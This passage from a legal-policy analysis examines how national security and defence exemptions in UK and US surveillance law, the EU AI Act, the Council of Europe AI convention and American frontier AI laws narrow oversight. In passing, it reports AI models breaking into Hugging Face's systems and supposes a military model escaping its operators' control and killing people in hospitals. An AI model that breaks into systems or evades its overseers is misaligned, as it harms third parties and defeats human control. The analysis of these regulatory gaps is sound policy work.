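The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data Protection Act 2018 gives the three intelligence agencies, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, a separate set of rules. These resemble the general rules in requiring the agencies to process data lawfully and fairly, keep it accurate and secure, and delete it when they no longer need it. When national security requires it, the agencies can set aside most of these rules, along with people's rights over their data and many of the data regulator's powers, but they must still have a lawful basis for processing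 data.

Other organisations, including private companies, can claim a national security or defence exemption from the general rules without prior approval. A cabinet minister can also sign a certificate, which counts as conclusive evidence that the exemption is needed. The certificate makes the exemption much harder to dispute but, unlike an American presidential waiver, does not create it. A person directly affected can appeal to a tribunal, which can quash the certificate if the minister had no reasonable grounds for signing it.

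Such appeals can succeed. In 2001, in a case brought by the member of parliament Norman Baker under an earlier statute, a tribunal quashed a certificate that let MI5 refuse to tell anyone whether it held a file on them. The tribunal accepted that MI5 would often need to refuse, but not that it needed to refuse every request without considering it.

A 2025 statute gave ministers the power to place police data under the intelligence agencies' data protection rules when officers handle the data jointly with an agency and a minister considers this necessary for national security. The applicable law may change while the investigation and the files stay the same, so the power could be used to relabel police work as intelligence work.

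The bulk records at issue in the Privacy International case are good evidence of shielding. The agencies had collected them for more than a decade before the government admitted it in November 2015. The tribunal later held that the collection had breached the right to privacy until that admission, because the public could not have known about it. In 2021 it declared the 1984 power incompatible with EU law. By then, Parliament had replaced that power with a statute that requires judges to approve warrants.

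### American agencies and Section 702

In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 lets citizens and permanent residents see and correct federal files about them. The CIA's director can exempt any of the agency's record systems from most of the Act, and other agencies can exempt classified records. To claim an exemption, an agency must publish a rule giving its reasons. Exempt agencies must still obey limits on disclosure and generally may not keep records of how people exercise their right to free speech. The Act does little for foreigners abroad, who are the main subjects of intelligence work.

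A different statute, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, governs much of the surveillance. It lets agencies obtain the communications of foreigners outside the United States from American companies, without a separate court order for each target. Each year a special court reviews the categories of intelligence the government wants and its procedures for choosing targets and handling the data. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) describes how the court rejected a new category for drug trafficking in February 2025. The judges wanted stricter rules on information about Americans, and approved an amended version in April.

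| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign targets under Section 702 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| Searches of Section 702 data about Americans by the FBI | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| Search terms about Americans used on message content by the NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center | 7,845 | 7,724 |
| Targets under the parts of the Act that require individual court orders | 602 | 606 |

The number of foreign targets rose by about a fifth in a year and was more than 500 times the number under individual orders. Agencies cannot target Americans, but they do collect messages between Americans and foreign targets. House Intelligence Committee Democrats defend the programme by citing strict rules on such messages and more than 50 reforms Congress made in 2024.

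The FBI's searches have fallen steeply from 119,383 in 2022, according to the Bureau's figures in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). ODNI attributes much of the decline to technical controls and greater caution. But Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the FBI had not tracked all its searches, so the true number could be much higher. She also objected that the 2024 law greatly increased the range of companies the government can compel to help.

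Much of the argument concerns whether an agency should need a warrant to search data it already holds for an American's messages. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that it should not, because the government may read what it lawfully owns, just as the FBI can obtain a suspect's tax return from the tax authority. But in February 2025 a federal judge became the first to require a warrant for such searches, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. The case has gone to an appeals court. The tax comparison is weak in one respect, because people know what is in their tax returns and send them to the government themselves.

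In *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, Patel (2026) argues that large language models are eroding the rules that protect Americans. These safeguards depend on an analyst entering a search term, so a model that summarised a whole collection could bring up an American's messages without anyone searching for that person.

### Surveillance after the statute lapsed

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. Many Democrats had refused to renew it while Bill Pulte, President Trump's temporary choice, ran the intelligence agencies, and some Republicans wanted a warrant rule. Collection continued, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders and instructions to companies stay in force until they run out. The special court reportedly approved another year in March, which would allow collection until 17 March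 2027. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) notes that nobody has tested this reading of the law in court.

The special court addressed a similar question in 2008, after an earlier surveillance law had expired. It held that it could still make a company obey an instruction issued before the expiry. Companies can also challenge instructions in that court.

As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to restore Section 702 through the annual defence bill. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew Section 702 before the new Congress took office, while Senator Ron Wyden and other critics opposed renewal without major reforms.

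The programme now depends on a court opinion that the public cannot read. *Senators, rights groups say Trump administration breaking law* (Starks, 2026) reports that Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff said in October that its release was overdue. EPIC, a privacy group suing for the opinion's release, says it describes "major compliance problems". Members of Congress with access to classified material can read it, but voters have to judge the programme without knowing how serious the problems are.

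Unless Congress acts, the agencies will generally need a court order for each target starting in March. In June, two senior Republican senators prepared for this by urging the administration to find other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order. Such an order could move surveillance from supervision by judges to supervision mainly by the executive branch. That would be displacement, but so far it is only a proposal.

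### Buying what a warrant would otherwise require

American agencies can also buy data. Federal law stops telephone and internet companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process, but it generally lets them and phone app makers sell data to other businesses. Data brokers collect this data and resell it, sometimes to the government. Privacy groups call this the data broker loophole, and more than 25 organisations asked Congress again in November 2026 to close it.

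The Supreme Court made buying data more attractive in 2018, when it ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a person's location history from a phone company. In a 2021 memo to Congress, the Defense Intelligence Agency said it did not read the ruling as covering data it bought. The agency had searched purchased location data for devices in the United States five times in two and a half years. Advisers to the director of national intelligence warned in 2022 that commercial data revealed sensitive facts about nearly everyone that the government could once get only through targeted surveillance. The National Security Agency later confirmed that it bought records of Americans' internet traffic. In 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to restrict such purchases, but the Senate did not take it up.

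Data purchases are the clearest sign of displacement in this field, since an agency can buy information that it would need a warrant to demand from a phone company. But some agencies were buying location data before the 2018 ruling, and nobody has published figures showing that purchases replaced warrants. Ordinary police forces buy the same data, so the cause is a gap in the rules for private companies more than a national security exemption. The gap is smaller in European law because the GDPR requires data brokers, like other companies, to have a legal basis for selling a person's data to an agency.

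### How European law reached American agencies

The GDPR generally lets companies send personal data abroad only if the data will remain well protected there. The European Commission can approve a country, or a scheme that companies there can join, if it finds the protection "essentially equivalent" to the Union's. Without this approval, companies must usually rely on contracts and check whether local law would undermine them.

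In 2013 the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems complained about Facebook's transfers of personal data to the United States after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the scale of American surveillance. The Court of Justice struck down the first transfer scheme, Safe Harbour, in 2015. It held that general access to the content of people's communications violated the essence of the right to privacy, and that Europeans had no legal remedy. In 2020 it struck down the replacement, Privacy Shield, because Section 702 and related programmes were not limited to what was strictly necessary and the official who handled complaints was not independent enough.

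The exemption for national security did not prevent these rulings. EU law covers data transfers from Facebook's Irish company to its American parent because they are transfers between businesses, even if an intelligence agency may read the data later. Article 4(2) did not exempt them either, because it protects the responsibilities of member states, not foreign governments. The GDPR also requires the Commission to examine a foreign country's national security laws before approving transfers.

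American officials complained of a double standard, with some justification. The Court of Justice can examine American interception in a case about data transfers, but EU law does not cover a French or German agency that taps a cable without help from a company. EU law did not cover British agencies' own interception either while Britain was a member, but after it left, the Commission had to assess that interception in 2021 before approving data transfers to Britain.

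The rulings changed American policy. In October 2022 President Biden signed Executive Order 14086, which requires American signals intelligence to be necessary and proportionate and, according to ODNI, protects people regardless of nationality or residency. It also set up a review body called the Data Protection Review Court, which can issue binding decisions on complaints from people in approved countries. The Commission approved a third scheme, the Data Privacy Framework, in 2023. The pressure came through companies such as Facebook's owner, Meta, which Ireland's data regulator fined €1.2 billion that year over its transfers. American business therefore had a strong reason to want a settlement.

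Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the new scheme. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in September 2025. It judged the scheme by the law as it stood in 2023 and found the review body independent enough. Latombe appealed in October 2025. The safeguards could also be weakened in the United States, because a president can change an executive order without Congress.

### Where the most intrusive work ended up

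Intelligence agencies still carry out the most intrusive surveillance themselves or obtain it through secret orders. This includes intercepting messages in bulk, breaking into phones and searching stored conversations. The exemptions did not push this work into the agencies, because Britain's GCHQ and the American National Security Agency were intercepting communications before any country had a data protection law. There is much stronger evidence that the exemptions shield the work from scrutiny, because the British bulk records stayed secret for over a decade. In the United States, ODNI's annual report does not count the people whom agencies target overseas outside the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, so the public cannot compare that surveillance with surveillance under Section 702.

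Governments may also have applied the national security label too broadly. Verfassungsblog cites the scandal over Pegasus, Israeli-made spyware that takes over phones, as a case in which authorities invoked national security broadly to avoid European oversight. The targets included journalists and opposition politicians. Such cases suggest that authorities describe other surveillance as national security work, though outsiders can rarely prove this without seeing the agency's reasons.

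The most useful lesson for someone drafting a new law is that duties on private suppliers survived where duties on the agencies did not. A company knows what it has been ordered to do, has lawyers, and can face large fines if it obeys an unlawful order, whereas a person under secret surveillance seldom knows enough to sue. The EU AI Act departs from this approach by extending its national security exclusion to private suppliers.

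A duty on suppliers works only when an agency needs a supplier that the law covers. An agency that can break into a network does not need the phone company's help, and American agencies can buy from brokers data that a phone company is not allowed to give them. The law would have to define suppliers broadly enough to include brokers, and it would still need another safeguard for work that an agency can do alone.

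## What do the EU AI Act and international AI agreements leave out?

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used for military and national security work, including those from private suppliers. However, the Act's main rules on catastrophic risk apply to companies that provide AI models. A model is the trained program at the core of a product such as ChatGPT, and a system is the whole product, including the interface and any tools or data the model can use. If the exemption covers only systems, a company that sells a frontier model to an army may still have to follow the Act's safety rules for the model itself.

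### The wording of Article 2(3)

The exemption in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act has three subparagraphs. The first excludes areas that EU law does not cover and preserves member states' powers over national security, no matter what type of body a state entrusts with the work. It does not mention AI systems, so a government could invoke it for a model or a training run. But it mostly restates a limit that the EU treaties already impose, and lawyers disagree about where that limit lies.

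The main exclusion, in the second subparagraph, removes AI systems from the Act to the extent that they are marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, including use by its own developer.

The third subparagraph exempts foreign systems whose output is used in the EU only for defence or national security. The Act normally covers a foreign system if someone uses its output in the EU, so without this exemption, a system in Virginia could fall under the Act because an intelligence officer in Berlin read its reports.

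The word "exclusively" matters most when a product has several kinds of customer. According to Recital 24, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, a company that markets one image-recognition system to both an army and a police force must comply with the Act, but the army can use the system without following the Act's rules for users. An army's use is also exempt if it adopts a system sold for civilian purposes. If a police force uses a military system, even temporarily, the Act applies and the police force must make sure the system complies.

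Recital 24 describes a broader exemption than the article it explains, because its opening sentence omits the word "exclusively" when it excludes military and security systems. EU courts do not let a recital override an article, so the article's narrower wording should prevail.

A supplier can therefore keep a military product outside the Act by building a separate version for military customers. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, the legal scholar who wrote the Verfassungsblog article on the exemption, expects suppliers with both civilian and military customers to need two versions. But she doubts that building systems solely for national security to escape the Act would be profitable, since the Act's requirements are fairly basic. This is a reasonable argument against expecting a large-scale shift to such systems, but it is weaker for products built on general-purpose models, because a civilian and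 a military product can share the same model, and training that model is the expensive part.

### Military systems that enter civilian use

The Act may apply too late to be of much use when a military system is repurposed for civilian use. Besliu (2026), in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, quotes Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi, who argued that by then regulators cannot fully examine how the developers collected their data and trained the model. Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, a legal research group, disputed that military AI has no governance, because defence systems must meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". Both could be right, since developers could meet a standard for battlefield performance without keeping the records that civilian law requires.

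The European Defence Fund, which pays for military research, supports several projects whose AI could later enter civilian use unnoticed. Besliu describes FaRADAI, an €18 million project on AI for military settings with little data, and EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million project to automate the handling of cyber incidents on military networks. Hensoldt and Indra, companies involved in these projects, also develop dual-use AI. Hensoldt said it had not deployed its mission computers or military sensors for civilian purposes. The Commission said the fund's role is limited to research and development, and no EU institution tracks the resulting systems after a project ends. Nobody has measured how often military AI enters civilian use unnoticed.

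### How national security entered the Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, excluded only AI systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. In December 2022, national governments in the Council of the EU adopted a position that added defence and national security to the exclusion, applied it to any type of entity, including private companies, and dropped the word "exclusively". The European Parliament's position of June 2023 kept the military-only exclusion. In the final negotiations in December 2023, the governments kept the added purposes and the coverage of private companies, but the agreed text restored the word "exclusively".

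France pressed hardest for the wider exemption, according to records of ambassadors' meetings that the journalism group Investigate Europe published in January 2025. In 2021 the governments had proposed a similarly worded exemption, for both public and private bodies, in a planned ePrivacy Regulation that the Commission later decided to withdraw.

The objectors included the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, the European Disability Forum and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Vogiatzoglou reports the fear that governments will invoke national security for ordinary border control. The Act has no procedure for catching such relabelling in advance. A government does not have to apply for the exemption, give public notice of its use or give reasons.

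### The dispute over the treaties

Vogiatzoglou argues that the AI Act's national security exemption, Article 2(3), contradicts the Court of Justice's 2020 data rulings, which kept telecom companies under EU law even when they carried out national security orders. The court's case law ranks above ordinary legislation, so on this view a future ruling could narrow the exemption to work that a state does without private help.

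The Act's drafters relied on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, but the court had held that this article does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. A better defence is that the 2020 rulings concerned a directive that already placed duties on telecom companies. The court refused to let governments cancel those duties, but did not say the EU must create new ones for every company that serves an army. Legislators can usually leave a subject out of a law, so the exemption would probably survive a challenge on this ground.

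In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, Constantino and van der Linden (2025) conclude more modestly from the same rulings that the treaty did not require the exemption. This conclusion is easier to defend, and it means the exemption was a political choice.

They also consider the best case for that choice, which is that some countries already have a good substitute for the Act. The Dutch intelligence law of 2017 requires the country's agencies to ensure that their data are accurate and complete and their algorithms trustworthy, much as the AI Act would. But other member states may have weaker rules, and the Act sets no minimum standard.

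Data protection law still applies to some exempt systems, because companies often collect the personal data that the systems use. But it does little about catastrophic risk, because a model could help someone design a pathogen without processing any personal data.

### Whether the exemption covers models

The Act's strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission counts loss of control over the model as a systemic risk. The duties have applied since August 2025 and became enforceable a year later, as reported in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

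The AI Act's wording suggests that its military exclusion does not cover models. The exclusion refers only to "AI systems", whereas the research exclusions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) refer to "AI systems or AI models". But the omission may have been an accident, because governments had largely settled the military wording by the end of 2022, before negotiators agreed on the chapter about models. If so, a court might extend the exclusion to models to serve the exclusion's purpose. A government could also rely on the first subparagraph of Article 2(3), which is not confined to systems. No court has yet ruled on the question.

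How much depends on the answer varies with who builds the model and who receives it.

A company that places an AI model on the EU market must meet the AI Act's duties for models, even if an army is one of its customers. The army's use is exempt. If soldiers connect the model to a targeting system, the Act does not regulate that system, but the company must still have assessed whether the model could, for example, help someone develop a biological weapon.

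Suppose the company retrains its model to answer questions about weapons that the public version refuses, and supplies the result only to a European defence ministry. The finished system is exempt because it is exclusively military. But the company would probably still have to assess the military version of the model for systemic risk, because that duty covers a model's whole life cycle, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a provider's later changes as part of the same model's life cycle.

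Enforcing that duty would be difficult. Under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, no member state has to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. A ministry could use this to keep the Commission's inspectors away from a classified version of a model. A contractor that adapted the model probably wouldn't have the duty at all. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and removing a model's safeguards takes far less. The Act covers models placed on the market in the Union, so it is even less likely to apply to a version that an American company supplies only to the American armed forces.

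The Act would almost certainly not apply to a model that a defence ministry trains in secret, even without the military exclusion. Its duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, which means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity". A ministry that trains a model for its own use does not place it on the market. The ministry could also rely on the first subparagraph of Article 2(3). The Act therefore does not require the ministry to test the model, report an accident or tell anyone that the model exists.

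If a private company trains the model from scratch and sells it only to the ministry, the sale is commercial, so the company may have duties that the ministry does not. The ministry could argue that it had entrusted the company with a national security task, which the first subparagraph protects whatever type of entity carries it out. This argument is stronger than it would be for an adapted commercial model, because the company has never offered this model to anyone else.

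Lawyers disagree most openly about models that a company uses only internally, a case that need not involve defence. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that the Act covers most internal use. A model usually needs software tools and permissions to do useful work, and adding these turns it into a system. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Since a company can put a system into service by using it itself, internal use in the EU could count as placing the model on the market.

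*Are you a GPAI model provider*, from the law firm Weil, takes the opposite view. It advises that purely internal models are generally outside the Act, provided they are not essential for providing a product or service and do not affect individuals' rights. Both conditions also come from Recital 97. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that the Commission counts some internal use as placing a model on the market. The practical difference may be small for frontier companies, because a model that writes much of the code for the next commercial model is arguably essential to a product, even if no customer uses it.

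Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo compares this with EU chemicals law, which separates small, controlled laboratory work from research aimed at a product. On this reading, the exclusion would cover a small model trained to study how such models work internally, but not one that helps a company improve its next product. The line is hard to draw because some purely scientific projects are enormous and general discoveries can later be used in products.

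Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service, except for testing in real-world conditions. The duty to assess systemic risk still covers the development of a model that a company later sells, but a company that abandons a model after training may never have that duty.

An accident in July 2026 showed that unreleased models can cause harm outside the company that developed them. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI found that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) discusses the incident and warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope.

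Together, the exclusions could cover a defence project from start to finish. Article 2(8) would exempt its research and training, and Article 2(3) would exempt the finished system once an army began using it. But a company that wanted to avoid the Act while developing a dangerous model would not need to call it a defence project, because the research exclusions would cover much of the work. This weakens the argument that the military exclusion in particular will draw frontier development into defence.

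### The 2026 amendments

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but kept the military exclusion. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed other parts of Article 2, but not paragraphs 3, 6 or 8. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the Act still covers models only when providers place them on the market. The changes took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*.

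The amendments mainly changed the dates for "high-risk" systems, such as certain AI tools for police, border control and recruitment. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight.

| Duties | Original date | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems by type of use, such as policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
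| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The delay also weakens the rule on repurposed military systems. If a police force adopts one before December 2027, the Act applies, including its outright bans, but most of its high-risk requirements will not yet be in force.

A new paragraph in the AI Act, Article 2(13), lets the Commission limit some of the Act's duties for AI in products such as medical devices where other EU safety laws already give equal or better protection. The limits must not reduce overall protection. Legislators could have made the military exclusion depend on a similar comparison with a defence ministry's internal rules, but the exclusion still applies however weak those rules are.

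### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires governments to make sure that AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Unlike the EU AI Act, it treats national security differently from defence.

Under Article 3(2), a country does not have to apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests. Those activities must still be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. A draft from December 2023 would have exempted only "essential" security interests, according to Constantino and van der Linden, but the final text dropped that word. The exemption is therefore wide, although a government can choose not to use it.

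Article 3(4) of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence excludes national defence entirely. The exclusion follows from the Council's 1949 statute, which puts defence outside its work, and does not reflect a judgment about the risks of AI.

Vogiatzoglou finds the national security exemption in the Council of Europe's AI convention hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights, the Council's best-known treaty, has no such exclusion. If an intelligence agency wrongs someone with an AI tool, that person can still go to the European Court of Human Rights. But a court that hears complaints after the harm is a poor safeguard against a catastrophe, and neither treaty requires governments to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

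The convention also excludes research on AI systems still in development, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception would not bring a dangerous experiment on a military model under the treaty, because the treaty already excludes defence.

### The UN scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members give governments summaries of research on AI's risks and benefits. The Assembly limited both the panel and a yearly meeting on AI policy between governments to non-military AI. Governments discuss military AI separately, mainly in the Assembly's disarmament committee and in talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons.

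The panel cannot regulate anyone, so this limit is different from a legal exemption, but it affects what governments know. The panel can study whether a commercial model could help with a cyberattack, and the findings would also be useful to an army that uses the model. But it has no mandate to examine how armed forces train their own models or what accidents they have had. The Geneva talks are unlikely to fill that gap because they concentrate on weapons that select and attack targets, not on laboratory safety.

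### Exemptions in national AI laws

Similar exemptions appear in many national frameworks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of 19 countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier AI developer. It reports that carve-outs comparable to the EU's "recur across the sample". This is weaker evidence than the paper's figures on civilian rules, because it mentions the carve-outs as a reason for leaving defence out of the study and does not count them. It also points out that governments often don't publish their defence rules on AI, so outsiders cannot tell whether a country has secret rules or none.

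South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, excludes AI developed and used only for national defence or national security, as specified by presidential decree. This exclusion is narrower than the EU's in that it does not cover a commercial model that the Korean army later adopts, because its maker did not develop it only for defence. It is wider in that it applies to "artificial intelligence" in general, which leaves less room to argue that a purely military model is still subject to the law.

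Italy's AI law of September 2025 excludes national security work by the intelligence services, defence work by the armed forces, and some work by the national cybersecurity agency and the police. These bodies must still respect constitutional rights and freedoms. Italy exempted this work as the EU did, although Italy, unlike the EU, clearly had the power to set detailed safety duties for it.

For now, many of these exemptions remove little protection against catastrophic risk, because the civilian rules are weak too. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the provisions they studied were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. The exemptions would matter much more if a legislature later imposed strong duties on developers and left the exemptions in place.

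## What do American frontier AI laws and presidential orders leave out?

The EU AI Act explicitly excludes military and security systems. The American states that regulate frontier AI have a less visible exemption, written into their definitions of catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require the largest developers to manage catastrophic risk, but they define it to exclude any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three definitions as virtually identical.

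### An exemption inside a definition

A company that sells a frontier model to the Pentagon must still meet its duties for that model, such as publishing and following a safety framework. But most of these duties concern catastrophic risk, so the company can leave out harm from lawful federal activity when it assesses the model. The table, based on the text of California's law in AGORA, shows where this makes a difference.

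| Duty under California's law | Does the federal exclusion narrow it? |
|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Yes, for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk; no, for protecting unreleased models from theft |
| Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model | Yes, for the summaries of risk; no, for basic facts such as intended uses |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | Yes |
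| Report a loss of control, or a theft of the model, that kills or injures someone | No |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | Yes, unless they report a breach of the law itself |

The clause is wider than a defence exemption because it covers every federal agency, including the tax authority and the weather service. It does not cover other countries' forces, so a developer must assess the risk from selling a model to the British army but can ignore the risk from the American army's lawful use of the same model. The federal activity must also be lawful, so the clause would not cover a soldier who used a model to make a toxin without authority. But a developer can rarely judge whether a classified programme is lawful, and will probably assume that it is.

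California legislators added the exclusion after the bill had passed one committee. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists it among the changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The remaining opponents were business groups, but the analysis does not link the exclusion to any of them.

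There is a sensible case for some exclusion of this kind. The definition counts expert help with creating a nuclear weapon, which is lawful, routine work at American weapons laboratories. Without an exclusion, a company whose model helped those laboratories would have to treat that help as a catastrophic risk. This justifies excluding harm that the government intends, but it is a poor reason to exclude accidents, and the wording does not distinguish between the two.

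### Military models that test the wording

Suppose the Navy runs a commercial model to defend its networks, and the model escapes its operators' control, spreads to hospital computers and causes deaths. California's definition covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and the Navy is a user. Whether the developer should have assessed this danger depends on whether the risk comes from the Navy's lawful decision to run the model, which the exclusion covers, or from the escape, which nobody authorised. The second reading is stronger, because the statute lists escape as a hazard in its own right and requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes.

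The answer matters less when the military uses the same model as civilian customers, since the developer must assess that model's tendency to escape anyway. It matters more for dangers specific to military use, such as giving a model access to weapons or hacking tools. After a fatal accident, the definition would no longer limit the duty to report. A developer has 15 days after discovering any loss of control that causes death or injury to report it to the state, but the Navy might never tell the developer about the accident.

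A company might instead make a version only for the Pentagon, perhaps one that refuses fewer questions about weapons. Supplying this version for use would count as deployment, and the company would have to publish a report if it had "substantially modified" the original. Each large developer sets its own criteria for what counts as a substantial modification. Removing refusals can take very little training, so a company could decide that it didn't need to publish a new report. If it did assess the version, it could leave out the Pentagon's lawful use but should still consider whether criminals could steal the model or insiders could misuse it. Handing over a prototype mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment.

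California's frontier AI law almost certainly doesn't apply to a federal laboratory that trains its own model. The law covers a "person" who trains a frontier model, and courts often read "person" as excluding governments. Its heaviest duties also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a government laboratory has a budget rather than revenue.

The Constitution is a larger obstacle. A state cannot regulate federal bodies unless Congress clearly consents, as Kentucky's dispute with Fort Knox showed, and Congress has consented for pollution but not for AI. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that a federally owned plant keeps this protection even when a private contractor runs it. California therefore probably could not regulate AI at Lawrence Livermore, a contractor-run nuclear weapons laboratory near San Francisco.

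The exclusion thus gives federal bodies little they did not already have. In practice, it mainly relieves private companies of a duty that the states could have imposed on them. European data protection law, by contrast, binds telecom companies even when they serve intelligence agencies that it cannot regulate.

The same exclusion appears in California's rules on whistleblowers. A safety employee who warns the state attorney general that a lawful military programme could cause a disaster has no protection under this law unless the company has also broken the law. An older California statute protects employees who report illegal conduct, but the conduct that worries the employee may be legal. Legislators also removed contractors from the new protections, so they don't cover outside staff who do defence work for a developer.

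### Redactions and federal contracts

California allows developers to make national security redactions only in the documents they publish. Developers decide what security requires, and no federal official has to certify the decision. The allowance does not cover the confidential incident reports and risk summaries that developers send to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so the state can receive facts that the public cannot see. The office must strongly consider national security before it passes an incident report to anyone else.

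Federal contracts can keep more from the public than redactions do. California's law does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a Pentagon contract forbids a company from revealing that a military version of its model exists, the company does not have to publish a report on that version. It would probably still have to assess it, because it can do that without telling outsiders.

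This provision works like a waiver but lacks a waiver's safeguards. No official has to find that the conflict is necessary, the relief lasts as long as the contract, and nobody reports it to a legislature. The agency and the company also write the contract, and both may prefer fewer disclosures.

Unlike its contract provision, the same law's incident-reporting provision sets a minimum standard for the federal rules that can replace California's. The Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's only if the federal rule is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's.

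### Executive Order 14409

No federal statute requires frontier developers in general to assess catastrophic risk, so defence work has no general federal duty to be exempt from. The nearest substitute is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It created a voluntary process for the government to test commercial models before their release.

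The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, has the central role. It had 60 days to work with the Treasury and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides after consulting other officials. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. An earlier outline of the order proposed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

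The order's tests cover fewer risks than the state laws. A benchmark of cyber capability would not show whether a model could help someone design a pathogen, a danger included in the states' definition of catastrophic risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to other possible gaps. Major developers could decline to take part, officials could define covered models too narrowly, and the review could be too short to find the risks.

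The White House completed the framework by its August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It did not publish the framework. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended briefings and spoke to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. It excludes open models, which anyone can download and developers cannot recall once released. During the review, companies would limit their own employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs of who used it.

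Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were close to public release. Reviewers might therefore never see an early research model used only inside a company, like the one in OpenAI's July accident.

The framework's secrecy drew several objections. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from left and right wanted the framework published, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview. Federal agencies also faced a lawsuit, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) notes that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. A Semafor columnist was less critical, arguing that the government was hiding little because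 it had hardly worked out how to evaluate such models.

### Voluntary testing in practice

The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing. A contributor to Just Security argues that the president would have needed authority from Congress to create a licensing system lawfully. But ten days after the president signed the order, the administration used a different power when the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to both.

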